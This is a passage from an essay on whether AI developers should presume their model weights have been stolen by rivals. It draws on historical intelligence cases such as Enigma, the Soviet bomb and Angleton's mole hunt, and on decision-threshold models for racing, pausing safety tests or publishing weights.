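If all of the doomers' assumptions held, a developer would have good reason to spend less on keeping states out. It would still need a separate reason to publish the weights, because a developer that can't stop one state may still be able to stop thousands of criminals, and do so fairly cheaply, as long as the weights aren't on a public website.

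## Historical cases of both mistakes

Governments have made both mistakes with secrets that predate AI. During the Second World War, Germany trusted a cipher that its enemies were reading, and soon afterwards American analysts discounted what Soviet spies had taken from the atomic bomb project. The CIA later spent years hunting for a senior Soviet spy in its own ranks whom nobody has ever found. China was also suspected of stealing an American warhead design, but it is still unclear how much it took or where the information came from.

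### Enigma

The German armed forces enciphered most of their important radio messages on Enigma, a machine that scrambled each letter with wired rotors and a plugboard. *Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024) gives the theoretical number of ciphering possibilities as 3 × 10¹¹⁴, although the machine was never that secure in use. German experts thought no enemy could read such a cipher regularly.

Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring of Germany's Enigma cipher machine in the 1930s, with help from documents that a German traitor sold to France. They shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939. Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park then read German air force, army and naval messages for much of the war.

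The Germans had plenty of warnings that their ciphers had been broken. In *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly top-secret study released by the NSA, Meyer describes how they found decrypts of their own messages among captured Polish papers in 1939. In August 1943, an agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading U-boat signals. The naval staff called this "very improbable" in its war diary but recorded that another careful check was under way. The US Navy history *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher* counts 48 major U-boat rendezvous between September 1943 and March 1944, and Allied forces appeared at 21 of them.

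The worst scare came in March 1944, after the Allies sank two supply ships, the *Charlotte Schliemann* and the *Brake*, within about a month in a remote part of the Indian Ocean. A U-boat commander who saw the *Brake* sink radioed that the supply meetings had presumably been "systematically compromised".

German investigators repeatedly concluded that the cipher was secure. The historian R. A. Ratcliff attributes this failure more to the organisation of German intelligence than to any flaw in the machine. *Search for Security* finds that the navy's investigators used poor methods and preferred to blame Allied agents and, above all, Allied radar and location equipment.

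These explanations were reasonable for any single loss. Allied radar and direction-finding, which locates a ship from its radio signals, were good. The British also supplied false explanations, usually by flying a reconnaissance aircraft over a target before attacking it. A disturbed rendezvous was therefore not much more likely with a broken cipher than without one, so by the updating rule it should have raised an investigator's suspicion only a little. The Indian Ocean sinkings were stronger evidence, because Allied patrols there were rarer. But the navy's investigation of those sinkings apparently concluded that direction-finding and analysis of radio traffic could have revealed the ships' positions.

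Investigators also looked for the wrong kind of failure, worrying that someone had captured or betrayed the settings and giving much less thought to whether an enemy could work them out. After the March scare, the navy sent its U-boats new instructions using settings based on crew members' names and service numbers. This would have defeated an enemy with a stolen list of settings, but it didn't keep out the codebreakers.

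In 1939, German experts saw that Enigma operators were weakening the cipher by enciphering each message's setting twice. But exploiting this would take either a special machine or a long job on punch-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had managed it. The Poles had in fact built such a machine. The Germans changed the procedure and added more plugboard connections, but did not investigate further.

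Nobody put all the evidence together. According to Meyer, the naval command apparently never learned of the Polish success, and the armed forces' cipher bureau never learned of the agent's report from Washington. A 1940 order from Hitler restricted who could know what. Because of personal dislike, an army officer who held the captured Polish papers also wouldn't let the bureau's senior expert see them.

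Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* describes the Germans' "stubborn belief" in Enigma's absolute security, but Meyer thinks they were more suspicious than they later admitted. By 1944 the Germans had spread their traffic over many more settings and told users not to send secret orders by Enigma. They trusted a teleprinter cipher more, but the Allies were reading that too.

The most effective change came earlier. In 1941 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, noticed that convoys were getting away from them. The High Command assured him that Enigma was safe, but he wasn't sure and added a fourth rotor anyway. His Atlantic U-boats began using it in February 1942, and Bletchley Park couldn't read their main cipher again until 13 December. The fourth rotor is a natural model for a hedge because it shut the Allies out for about ten months, even though the German navy never established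 that they had broken in.

The new four-rotor machine might have kept British codebreakers out for longer. But a U-boat mistakenly used it to send a message before the changeover and then repeated the message on three rotors, which let the British work out the new rotor's wiring. U-boats also had to send weather reports that shore stations could read on three-rotor machines, so they set the fourth rotor to a neutral position for those reports. In October 1942, British sailors took codebooks from a sinking U-boat. The codebreakers used them to find the settings for three rotors from the weather reports, which left only 26 positions of the fourth to try.

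The harm the false belief did to Germany is hard to separate from everything else that went wrong for its navy. In May 1943, the Allies sank 41 U-boats and Dönitz withdrew from the North Atlantic. By August they had nearly destroyed his fleet of supply submarines, often by attacking refuelling points they knew about from decrypts. But they also had more aircraft, more escorts and better radar. The months when the fourth rotor kept the Allies from reading U-boat messages don't give a clean comparison either. U-boats did great damage off the American coast in early 1942, but American ships were then sailing alone past brightly lit cities, and the Germans were reading the Allied convoy cipher.

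The Allies kept the secret for more than 25 years after the war. When a Polish book revealed the prewar success in 1967, former German officers dismissed the claim as wishful thinking. In 1970, Heinz Bonatz, who had headed the German navy's own codebreaking service, argued that the Allies would never have kept quiet about such a triumph. According to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), Germany's wartime codemakers accepted the truth only in 1974, when the British government confirmed it.

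### The Soviet atomic bomb

After 1945, American officials expected the United States to be the only country with atomic bombs for years. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build one, and that President Truman thought it never would. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was less confident, but its forecasts became less accurate as it revised them (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

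| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates.

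The analysts relied mainly on evidence about uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed that the Soviet Union had no high-grade ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the supply elsewhere and restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. But the Soviets were already mining poorer deposits in the Urals that Western analysts didn't know about.

Better evidence came from an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, who reported in January 1947 that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and analysts calculated that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The Soviets could not have produced that much if the estimates of their uranium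 reserves were right. The analysts kept the estimates and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

The analysts also had reason to suspect spies. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with evidence of atomic espionage, and Britain had imprisoned the physicist Alan Nunn May the following year. But the analysts thought the shortage of good ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from spying or from captured German scientists.

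The United States relied on its nuclear monopoly while it held down military spending in the late 1940s, but it took one useful precaution. From 1947, the Air Force developed a system to detect foreign nuclear tests, although CIA analysts thought such a test was years away. On 3 September 1949, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters (Burr 2009). This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had natural causes, such as earthquakes. On 20 September, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

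The source of the Soviets' speed became clear only later. In October, a senator asked the CIA's director why the Soviets had found "the very best way to do this job" without help. Part of the answer came in February 1950, when Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. He had given the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb, and their first device closely followed the American design. Yet Steury notes that a CIA estimate in July 1950 still stated that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the project.

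Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they would probably have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951. Their actual test came almost four years before the date the CIA considered most probable, so the theft accounts for at most about half of the CIA's error. The rest came from underestimating Soviet industry and uranium supplies.

The mistaken forecast probably harmed the United States less than the Soviet bomb itself did. The bomb helped prompt a huge American military build-up and made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South. A correct forecast would have prevented neither, but it would have given Washington more time to decide how to respond. It might also have led Washington to start the build-up sooner. The Soviets had kept their programme secret partly to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up.

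### James Angleton's search for a mole

From 1954 to 1974, James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff, whose job was to protect the agency from foreign spies. Royden (2011) writes in *A Fixation on Moles*, an article in a classified CIA journal, that Angleton became convinced that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had moles at high levels of the CIA. He thought the KGB was using them to help it plant false agents on the Americans.

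Angleton had reason to fear this. His friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, had turned out to be a Soviet spy. In December 1961, a KGB officer named Anatoliy Golitsyn defected and told the CIA that it had a mole too. He offered only thin clues: the man's codename was Sasha, he had served in Germany, and his surname began with K. Golitsyn also warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him.

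That warning made Golitsyn's story very hard to disprove. Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, had approached the CIA in Geneva in 1962 and defected early in 1964, a few weeks after Lee Harvey Oswald assassinated President Kennedy. Nosenko said he had seen the KGB's file on Oswald and that the KGB had never recruited him. He contradicted Golitsyn on several points, and had lied about his rank and about a telegram ordering him home. Angleton and leading officers in the CIA's Soviet division concluded that Nosenko was the false defector Golitsyn had told them to expect.

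But a genuine defector might lie to seem more important or to persuade the Americans to take him in quickly. Nosenko's lies gave the CIA a reason to check what he said, and it could check some of it. A later CIA study criticised the Soviet division for treating even "confirmable information" from a supposedly tainted source with suspicion. Giving the CIA something valuable could make a source look like a KGB agent trying to win its trust, but a source who gave it nothing looked like a fraud.

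The CIA held Nosenko for about three and a half years, mostly in solitary confinement and partly in a concrete cell built for him. The Soviet division ran the detention, and Angleton later said he had opposed the harsh interrogation. Nosenko never confessed to being a plant. The agency's security office reviewed his case and cleared him in 1968, and the CIA then hired him as a consultant.

Investigators also searched the files of the CIA's own officers. In *Molehunt* (1992), the journalist David Wise describes how suspicion fell on Peter Karlow, who had served in Germany and whose surname began with K, as the mole's supposedly did. The CIA forced him out in 1963. Other officers, including Paul Garbler and Richard Kovich, kept their jobs, but the suspicion damaged their careers. None was a spy, and Congress passed a law in 1980 that allowed the agency to compensate them. A member of Angleton's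 own staff eventually compiled a case that Angleton was the mole.

The damage to operations against the Soviet Union is harder to measure. The CIA study found that the theory, which the agency called the "Monster Plot", had made it harder to develop new sources and cast doubt on existing ones. The study could not give a full account because searching the many case files would have taken too long. Officers who expected a Soviet volunteer to be a plant also had little reason to recruit him, and the files would not include the information he might have provided.

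Pursuing the wrong suspect can protect the real spy. In 1965, Norway followed a lead from Golitsyn and arrested Ingeborg Lygren, a former secretary at its Moscow embassy. She was innocent, and the authorities released her after about three months. The actual spy was Gunvor Haavik, another former secretary at the embassy, who kept working for the KGB until Norway caught her in 1977.

Angleton lasted as long as he did partly because few people felt able to challenge him. *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* (Robarge, 2009) quotes a colleague who compared Angleton to the Delphic Oracle and said that others "accepted on faith" pronouncements they didn't fully understand. Angleton resigned in December 1974, after the press exposed the CIA's spying on Americans at home. The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018) reports that in 1978 the agency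 asked Cleveland Cram, a veteran officer, to write a history of the counterintelligence staff. The agency didn't release Royden's article and the study of the Monster Plot to the public until 2019.

No investigation could prove that there had never been a mole, but nobody has found the kind Golitsyn described, even in the KGB records that reached the West after the Soviet Union collapsed. Whether Nosenko was a genuine defector is still disputed. A congressional committee concluded in 1979 that he had lied about Oswald, but did not establish why, and Tennent Bagley, his original CIA handler, kept arguing that he was a plant. *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014) records a conference at which Bagley and Royden sat on the same panel.

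Angleton's mole hunt may also have made the CIA more likely to make the opposite mistake, overlooking a real spy. In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames began selling the names of the agency's Soviet agents to the KGB, and the agents started to disappear. The CIA took almost nine years to catch him. Critics blamed the delay partly on a reluctance to start another hunt like Angleton's.

### The W88 warhead

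The W88 is a compact nuclear warhead for the missiles on American submarines. In the early 1990s, Chinese nuclear tests suggested that China was developing smaller and lighter warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* reports that American officials doubted Chinese scientists could have done this without help and suspected theft.

The tests alone were weak evidence, because Chinese scientists could have made the advance themselves. Then in 1995 a Chinese volunteer gave the CIA a pile of documents, one of which contained classified details of the W88. The CIA later believed he was working for Chinese intelligence. That made his motives unclear, but the document still showed that China had classified information about the warhead.

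The source of the information was much less clear. Details of the W88 had gone to hundreds of recipients in the government, the armed forces and private companies. But an Energy Department inquiry concentrated on Los Alamos, which had designed the warhead, and on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist there. The FBI pursued him for about three years. A Justice Department review later criticised the Energy Department for giving the FBI a much firmer account of the theft and its likely source than the evidence supported.

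Lee's name became public in March 1999, during a political row about China. In May, a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported, in a declassified document, that China had stolen classified information on every warhead then deployed on America's long-range missiles, and that the thefts had put China's design knowledge "on a par with our own".

The government's own damage assessment, published in April, was more cautious. Officials from the intelligence agencies and the weapons laboratories prepared it, and an independent panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed it (Carnegie Endowment, 1999). The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* also concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, including basic design information on the W88, and that this had probably sped up its work on future weapons.

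But the assessment couldn't establish how much China had taken, or whether it had any blueprints. Chinese scientists had also learned from conferences, publications, leaks to the press and their own research, and the agencies couldn't say how much each source had contributed. They thought China was more likely to have used the American information to guide its own designs than to copy a warhead. They had not yet seen any new Chinese nuclear weapon in service as a result.

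In December 1999, prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling classified information, but did not charge him with giving the W88 design to China. He had copied large amounts of weapons data onto an unsecured computer network and portable tapes, a serious security breach whatever his reasons. He spent 278 days in jail awaiting trial, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge released him and apologised for how the government had treated him. In 2006, the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks of his name and private information.

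In April 1999, the Energy Department responded to the affair by suspending work on the weapons laboratories' classified computers to improve security. It then introduced lie-detector tests for staff in sensitive jobs, and Congress set up a new agency to run the nuclear weapons programme. Many Asian American scientists felt they were under suspicion because of their origins, and some academic groups urged them not to apply for jobs at the laboratories.

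Some of the new security was overdue, as Lee's tapes had shown, but the lie detectors were a poor way to find spies. In a 2003 review, the National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 innocent people.

By concentrating on Lee, the FBI also lost time it could have spent on other possible sources. It widened its investigation in 1999, but nobody has publicly established who gave China the information. If the volunteer's document was accurate about what China had, a theft or leak did occur. The false presumption was about where it happened and who was responsible.

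### What carries over to AI models

A navy that suspects its cipher has been broken can replace it. The enemy keeps the messages it has already read but can't read new ones, as Bletchley Park found in 1942. A developer can't make a stolen model stop working and can only protect later models. Enigma is therefore most useful as a comparison when a rival may still be inside the developer's network and taking each new checkpoint. The Soviet bomb is closer to a single theft of a finished model, since tighter security at Los Alamos could not have taken back what Fuchs had already passed on.

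The argument that a rival short of chips could do little with stolen weights may be right, but the CIA's analysts made a similar argument about uranium ore and kept to it after the calcium shipments had given them good reason to doubt it. A developer that relies on a chip shortage should decide in advance what evidence would change its mind, such as unexplained equipment purchases or a new data centre using more power than the rival's known chips need.

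German investigators failed partly because the army, the navy and the intelligence services each held different pieces of evidence. An AI company has its own access logs, while its government may have an agent's report or an intercepted message that the company isn't allowed to see. Neither piece may seem alarming on its own. The American damage assessment of 1999 did bring the agencies and the laboratories together, but even they couldn't separate theft from independent work. That distinction could be easier to make with model weights, because investigators can match a copy to the original if they obtain one, which isn't possible with a scientist's knowledge of warheads.

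Four cases can't show how often either mistake happens. Historians know about Enigma because the British eventually chose to reveal that they had broken it, and a state that is still reading a rival's messages has good reason to keep quiet. The cases also leave out successful secrets, because a cipher that nobody broke provides no example of false confidence. People also don't usually remember a suspicion of theft as a mistake if it led to a real spy. The British Army was right to change all its cipher systems after capturing a German listening unit in North Africa in 1942.

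The cases also unfolded far more slowly than an AI race might. Truman announced the Soviet test less than a month after it happened, but only because the Air Force had built a system to detect one. The CIA took about four years to clear Nosenko, and German codemakers did not learn that Enigma had been broken until 29 years after the war. A developer with a six-month lead would have to decide long before it could get an answer that took years to reach.

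## Which mistake costs more

A developer that can estimate the probability of theft can weigh the two mistakes against each other. Let *P* be its estimate given all the evidence, including the fact that it has detected none. Let *S* be the cost of wrongly assuming secrecy and *T* the cost of wrongly assuming theft, each measured against the outcome of acting on the truth.

If the developer acts as if its weights are secret, it is wrong with probability *P*, so the mistake costs *PS* on average. If it acts as if a rival has them, it is wrong with probability 1 − *P*, and the average cost is (1 − *P*)*T*. Acting as if robbed is better when *PS* is greater than (1 − *P*)*T*, which simplifies to

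*P* > *T* / (*S* + *T*).

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived a rule of the same form for doctors. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and *H* is the harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing *B* with *S* and *H* with *T* makes the two formulas identical.

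Jeffrey (1956) points out in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that a choice between two actions often depends only on the ratios of certain differences in value. Here the ratio is *S* to *T*, so the developer doesn't need to put an absolute value on a disaster. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If wrongly assuming secrecy is five times as bad, the threshold is 17 per cent, and if twenty times as bad, about 5 per cent.

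*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. *S* may be much smaller than that loss because, as before, it counts only the harm that the developer could have avoided by acting differently.

### Slowing down or racing

Suppose a developer must choose between slowing down for safety work and racing. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

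| | The weights are secret | A rival has stolen the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 100 | 20 |
| Race | 40 | 50 |

Racing unnecessarily gives up 60 units, so *T* is 60. Slowing down after a theft gives up 30, so *S* is 30. The threshold is 60/90, or 67 per cent. The developer in the earlier example put the probability of theft at 26 per cent after detecting nothing, so it should slow down. Slowing down would give it an average payoff of about 79 units, compared with 43 for racing.

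If the rival would use the extra time to gain a lasting military advantage, slowing down after a theft might yield −100 instead of 20. *S* would then rise to 150 and the threshold would fall to 60/210, or 29 per cent. At 26 per cent the developer should still slow down, but slowing down would now average 48 and not slowing down 43.

Near the threshold, the two policies have almost the same expected payoff, so a developer loses little on average if its estimate of *P* is off by a few points. It can lose much more by misjudging the payoffs, since changing one of the four moved the threshold by 38 points.

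The payoff from racing against a thief matters just as much. If the rival can steal each new model too, racing might yield only 10 units instead of 50. With the other payoffs at their original values, the developer should then slow down even if it is certain of the theft. Harjas (2026) similarly argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that racing to build a superhuman AI researcher before American companies can keep out a state's hackers risks handing it to China and losing the lead they could have used for safety work.

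### Falling behind or rushing

A simpler version shows what drives the answer. Suppose that racing adds a danger *R*, because the developer rushes its model, and that this danger is the same whether or not there was a theft. Suppose also that falling behind a thief would do harm *F*, and that racing prevents all of it. Racing then costs *R* for certain and saves *F* with probability *P*, so it is worthwhile only if

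*P* > *R* / *F*.

In the earlier example, four months of tests lowered the risk of disaster by three percentage points, so skipping them all makes *R* equal to 3. The threshold then depends on how bad falling behind would be, measured in the same points.

| Harm from falling behind a thief | Probability of theft above which racing is better |
|---|---|
| 2 points | None |
| 4 points | 75% |
| 6 points | 50% |
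| 15 points | 20% |
| 30 points | 10% |

If racing prevents only half the harm, each threshold doubles, and the developer in the second row should never race either.

Two people can therefore agree that the probability of theft is 26 per cent and still disagree about what to do. Someone who puts the harm from falling behind at 6 points would keep testing, while someone who puts it at 15 would race. Better access logs would settle the disagreement only if they changed the probability a lot.

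The American debate about slowing down AI divides people in much the same way, although most of it isn't about suspected theft. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, called for a slower pace. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) relays a Reuters report that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the country would lose its edge over China. The headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the same complaint. People who hold this view think *F* is high.

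Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, takes the safety case for slowing down as given. Parrack thinks the United States can slow down and keep its lead because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, while its research lead is only a few months. If that is right, *F* is fairly low even after a theft, unless the rival wants the model for a few well-chosen attacks.

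Harjas's argument doesn't fit neatly on either side. A person can think falling behind China would be terrible and still oppose racing because they believe racing with poor security wouldn't prevent it.

### Beyond the size of the loss

The formula reduces each mistake to one number, and the table below compares what goes into that number. It treats racing and publishing separately because they do very different damage.

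| | Slowing down after a hidden theft | Racing when nobody has stolen the weights | Publishing weights that were still secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | Slight if the rival can barely run the copy, perhaps decisive if it can automate research | A higher chance of disaster, with most to lose if the real lead is long | Large for a dangerous model, small if open models are nearly as good |
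| Can the developer undo it? | It can end the pause but can't recover the lost months | It can go back to testing, unless a disaster comes first or the rival has sped up too | No |
| Who bears the harm? | The developer, its country and anyone counting on a head start to make repairs | Potentially everyone, including the rival | Victims of misuse anywhere, and the developer's sales |
| Does the mistake come to light? | Often, but perhaps decades later | Seldom | Almost never |
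| Does acting on the belief make it true? | No, and overconfidence may lead to more thefts | No, but the rival may speed up as if it had stolen something | Yes, because the rival can download the weights |

A developer that bears only part of the harm will use the wrong threshold. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a private laboratory that decides when to release weights by weighing its profit against only a share of the harm from the release. The same error can occur with racing. Suppose rushing adds 3 points of danger and falling behind would do 6 points of harm, so society benefits from racing only if the probability of theft is above 50 per cent. If the developer bears all of the loss from falling behind but only a third of the danger from rushing, its own threshold is 17 per cent. At a 26 per cent probability of theft, it would race even though society would be better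 off if it didn't.

False confidence in secrecy also tends to be easier to discover than a false belief in a breach. A Soviet test showed within weeks that the CIA's forecast was wrong, and Britain eventually revealed that it had broken Enigma. No comparable event could have shown James Angleton that there was no mole. A developer that wrongly believes its model was stolen, races, and stays ahead may well conclude that racing worked. Publishing the model destroys the evidence, because once anyone can download it, finding a copy on a rival's computers doesn't show that the rival stole it. The best-known stories may therefore make false confidence in secrecy look like the more common mistake whether or not it is.

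The formula assumes that the developer's choice doesn't change *P*, so *P* must be the probability that the theft has already happened. Publishing the weights ensures that the rival can get them, and this new access counts as part of *T*.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors that if they define a disease by the events its treatment should prevent, they count those events twice, once in the probability and once in the payoffs. A developer can make a similar mistake by raising its estimate of theft "to be safe". Suppose wrongly assuming secrecy is five times as bad as wrongly assuming theft, so the developer should act if the probability of theft is above 17 per cent. That threshold already allows for how bad a theft would be. If the evidence supports a probability of 10 per cent and the developer doubles it to 20 per cent to be safe, it will act when it shouldn't.

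### Each decision has its own threshold

Neither mistake is always worse, because a developer that suspects theft must make many decisions, and *S* and *T* differ for each. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that deciding whether the evidence for a hypothesis is strong enough requires considering how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the danger of such errors inductive risk.

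Jeffrey replied that the harm from being wrong about even a single hypothesis depends on how it is used. Someone might be confident enough in the safety of a batch of polio vaccine to give it to pet monkeys but not to children. He concluded that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide how to act on them.

Several decisions depend on whether "A rival has stolen our weights" is true, as with the hypothesis about the vaccine. The costs here are invented, and each row has its own scale.

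| Decision | Cost of acting if there was no theft (*T*) | Cost of not acting if there was (*S*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the government of a possible theft | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Replace access keys and search for an intruder | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| Ask hospitals and power companies to repair their systems sooner | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Cancel four months of safety tests | 60 | 30 | 67% |
| Publish the weights | 95 | 5 | 95% |

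At 26 per cent, the developer should take the first three steps but not the last two. It would then be treating its weights as stolen for some decisions and as secret for others. This is consistent because it uses the same probability for every decision.

Warning the authorities is the least risky step, and American developers have already taken it over a different threat, distillation, as Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Such a warning does little harm if it states how uncertain the developer is. It does more harm if officials treat it as proof, as the FBI did with the Energy Department's overconfident account of the W88 leak, or if they make a public accusation that starts a dispute with China. Officials will also stop reading the warnings if a developer sends one every week.

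Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that to report a probability, a scientist must accept that it is the right one, and that this too requires deciding when the evidence is good enough. An analyst faces that decision when choosing whether to report 26 per cent today or spend another month on the logs. But the analyst can still avoid tailoring the estimate to one use. If the security team reports 60 per cent because it wants the government to take notice, the research managers may cancel tests they would have kept if the estimate had been 26 per cent.

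### When theft is certain, publish?

Even certainty about a theft may not justify publishing. Commey considers a state that already has an equivalent model, whether by theft or by its own efforts. Publishing with safeguards then gives the state nothing new, but it does help defenders and honest users. It also helps less capable criminals, and the developer can't take it back. In Commey's model, publishing is better if

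*b* + *h* − *m* > *ρI*,

where *b* is the yearly benefit to ordinary users, *h* is the yearly harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, *m* is the added yearly misuse, *I* is a one-off cost for being unable to recall the weights, and *ρ* is the rate at which the model discounts the future.

In this example, *b* is 2, *h* is 5, *I* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.35. The value of *ρ* is Commey's baseline rate, and the other numbers are invented. If *m* is 4, the left side is 3 and the right side is 3.5, so the developer should keep the weights private even though the state has them. *S* is then negative, so no probability of theft would be high enough to justify publishing. If *m* is 3, the developer should publish.

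Commey's simulations are more favourable to publication than the 95 per cent figure in the table. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was the best policy in 44 per cent. Giving selected defenders a head start before publishing was best in 31 per cent, and keeping access under the developer's control was best in only 18 per cent. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32 per cent of cases.

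The simulations also suggest that it matters more to know how much harm opportunistic misuse would do than whether the model has been stolen. The share of cases in which controlled access was best fell from 25 per cent when sophisticated adversaries were slowest to obtain an equivalent model to 13 per cent when they were fastest. But that share rose from under 3 per cent to 38 per cent as the harm from opportunistic misuse went from its lowest range to its highest. A developer thinking of publishing should therefore spend at least as much effort working out what everyone else would do with the model as finding out whether one state already has it.

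### Looking before acting

A developer can often investigate before it decides. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) covers the same option in medicine, with two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test first.

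In the second version of the slowdown example, *S* is 150 and *T* is 60. Suppose an investigation would always give the right answer, at a loss of 10 units. A developer that would otherwise slow down gains *PS* on average from investigating, which is more than 10 if *P* is above about 7 per cent. One that would otherwise race gains (1 − *P*)*T* on average, which is more than 10 if *P* is below about 83 per cent. A developer should therefore investigate first if *P* is between those figures.

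A real investigation can't prove that no theft occurred, so it is worth less and the range is narrower. The range narrows further if the investigation takes months, because the developer has to slow down or race in the meantime.

### Smoke detectors and snakes

The threshold comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers developed for decisions based on unclear evidence. Its usual form applies to a single piece of evidence, such as a rival's sudden jump in performance. Let *P* now be the probability before the developer sees this evidence. It should act as if robbed if the evidence is more likely after a theft than without one by a factor greater than

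((1 − *P*) / *P*) × (*T* / *S*).

At 26 per cent, the original payoffs for slowing down and racing justify racing only if the evidence is nearly 6 times as likely after a theft as without one. With the second version of the payoffs, about 1.1 times is enough. A jump by a rival that is three times as likely after a theft would therefore justify racing under the second version but not under the original.

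Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains that frequent false alarms are normal when a response takes little effort and a missed danger would do great harm. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should flee whenever there is more than a 1 per cent chance of a lion. At that threshold, 99 out of 100 escapes by a healthy animal are false alarms. People accept smoke detectors that react to burnt toast for the same reason.

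Warning the government resembles this case, but racing doesn't. Nesse's rule also assumes the response gives complete protection. An animal whose escape route ran along a cliff edge would need to be much surer it had heard a lion before fleeing.

Error management theory applies the same reasoning to human psychology, holding that evolution favoured biases towards the less harmful mistake. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) shows that the best bias can be towards either belief or doubt. Mistaking a snake for a stick is more dangerous than the reverse, so people should be quick to see snakes. But a woman who wrongly trusts a man's promise to help raise a child may suffer far more than one who wrongly doubts it, so the theory predicts scepticism about such promises.

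Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, cite Philip Tetlock's argument that a state does better to overestimate its rivals' hostility than to trust them and risk an attack. But they add that when two parties both bias their judgements to avoid the worse mistake, each may exaggerate its bias to make up for the other's. Two AI developers that each presume the worst could drive each other to cut more and more tests, even though neither has stolen anything.

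People can be cautious without holding a false belief. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, found in a model and an experiment that when one mistake was worse than another, people made the less serious mistake more often and so made the worse one less often. They treat this separately from biased thinking. Likewise, a developer that puts the chance of a theft at 2 per cent can warn its government without believing that a theft is likely.

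### One decision or many

The owner of a smoke detector puts up with dozens of false alarms and may one day escape a fire, so the owner's losses over time roughly match the average. The makers can also test thousands of detectors and adjust their sensitivity. A developer deciding whether to pause before it trains a model that can automate AI research may face that choice only once, and will get one of the outcomes in the table rather than their average.

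Weighing outcomes by their probability can still be sensible for a single choice. Jeffrey's example is a skater who wonders whether the ice will hold and can't arrange to fall only partway in. But a developer facing a single choice has no record of earlier decisions to learn *P*, *S* or *T* from, and if the result is a disaster, it may get no later chance to make up the loss.

The best response to a possible threat can change when the decision is repeated. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, modelled an animal that has to keep feeding and loses energy whenever it flees. If predators are rare, it can run from a faint noise and eat later. If they are common and likely to remain so, it would starve if it ran every time, so it should become less willing to flee as the danger grows. Standard signal detection theory, which treats each decision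 as the only one, predicts that it should become more willing to flee.

A developer that cancels its tests at every sign of theft is in a similar position. If state hackers are a permanent threat, testing will be no safer next year, and by then the developer will have built several models on top of ones it never properly checked. A lasting rise in the probability of theft can therefore be a poor reason to keep postponing the tests. Unlike the animal, though, the developer can make its surroundings safer. Postponing a test for two months to install defences that work may be sensible if the developer then runs the test.

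## Choosing a policy when the probability of theft is unknown

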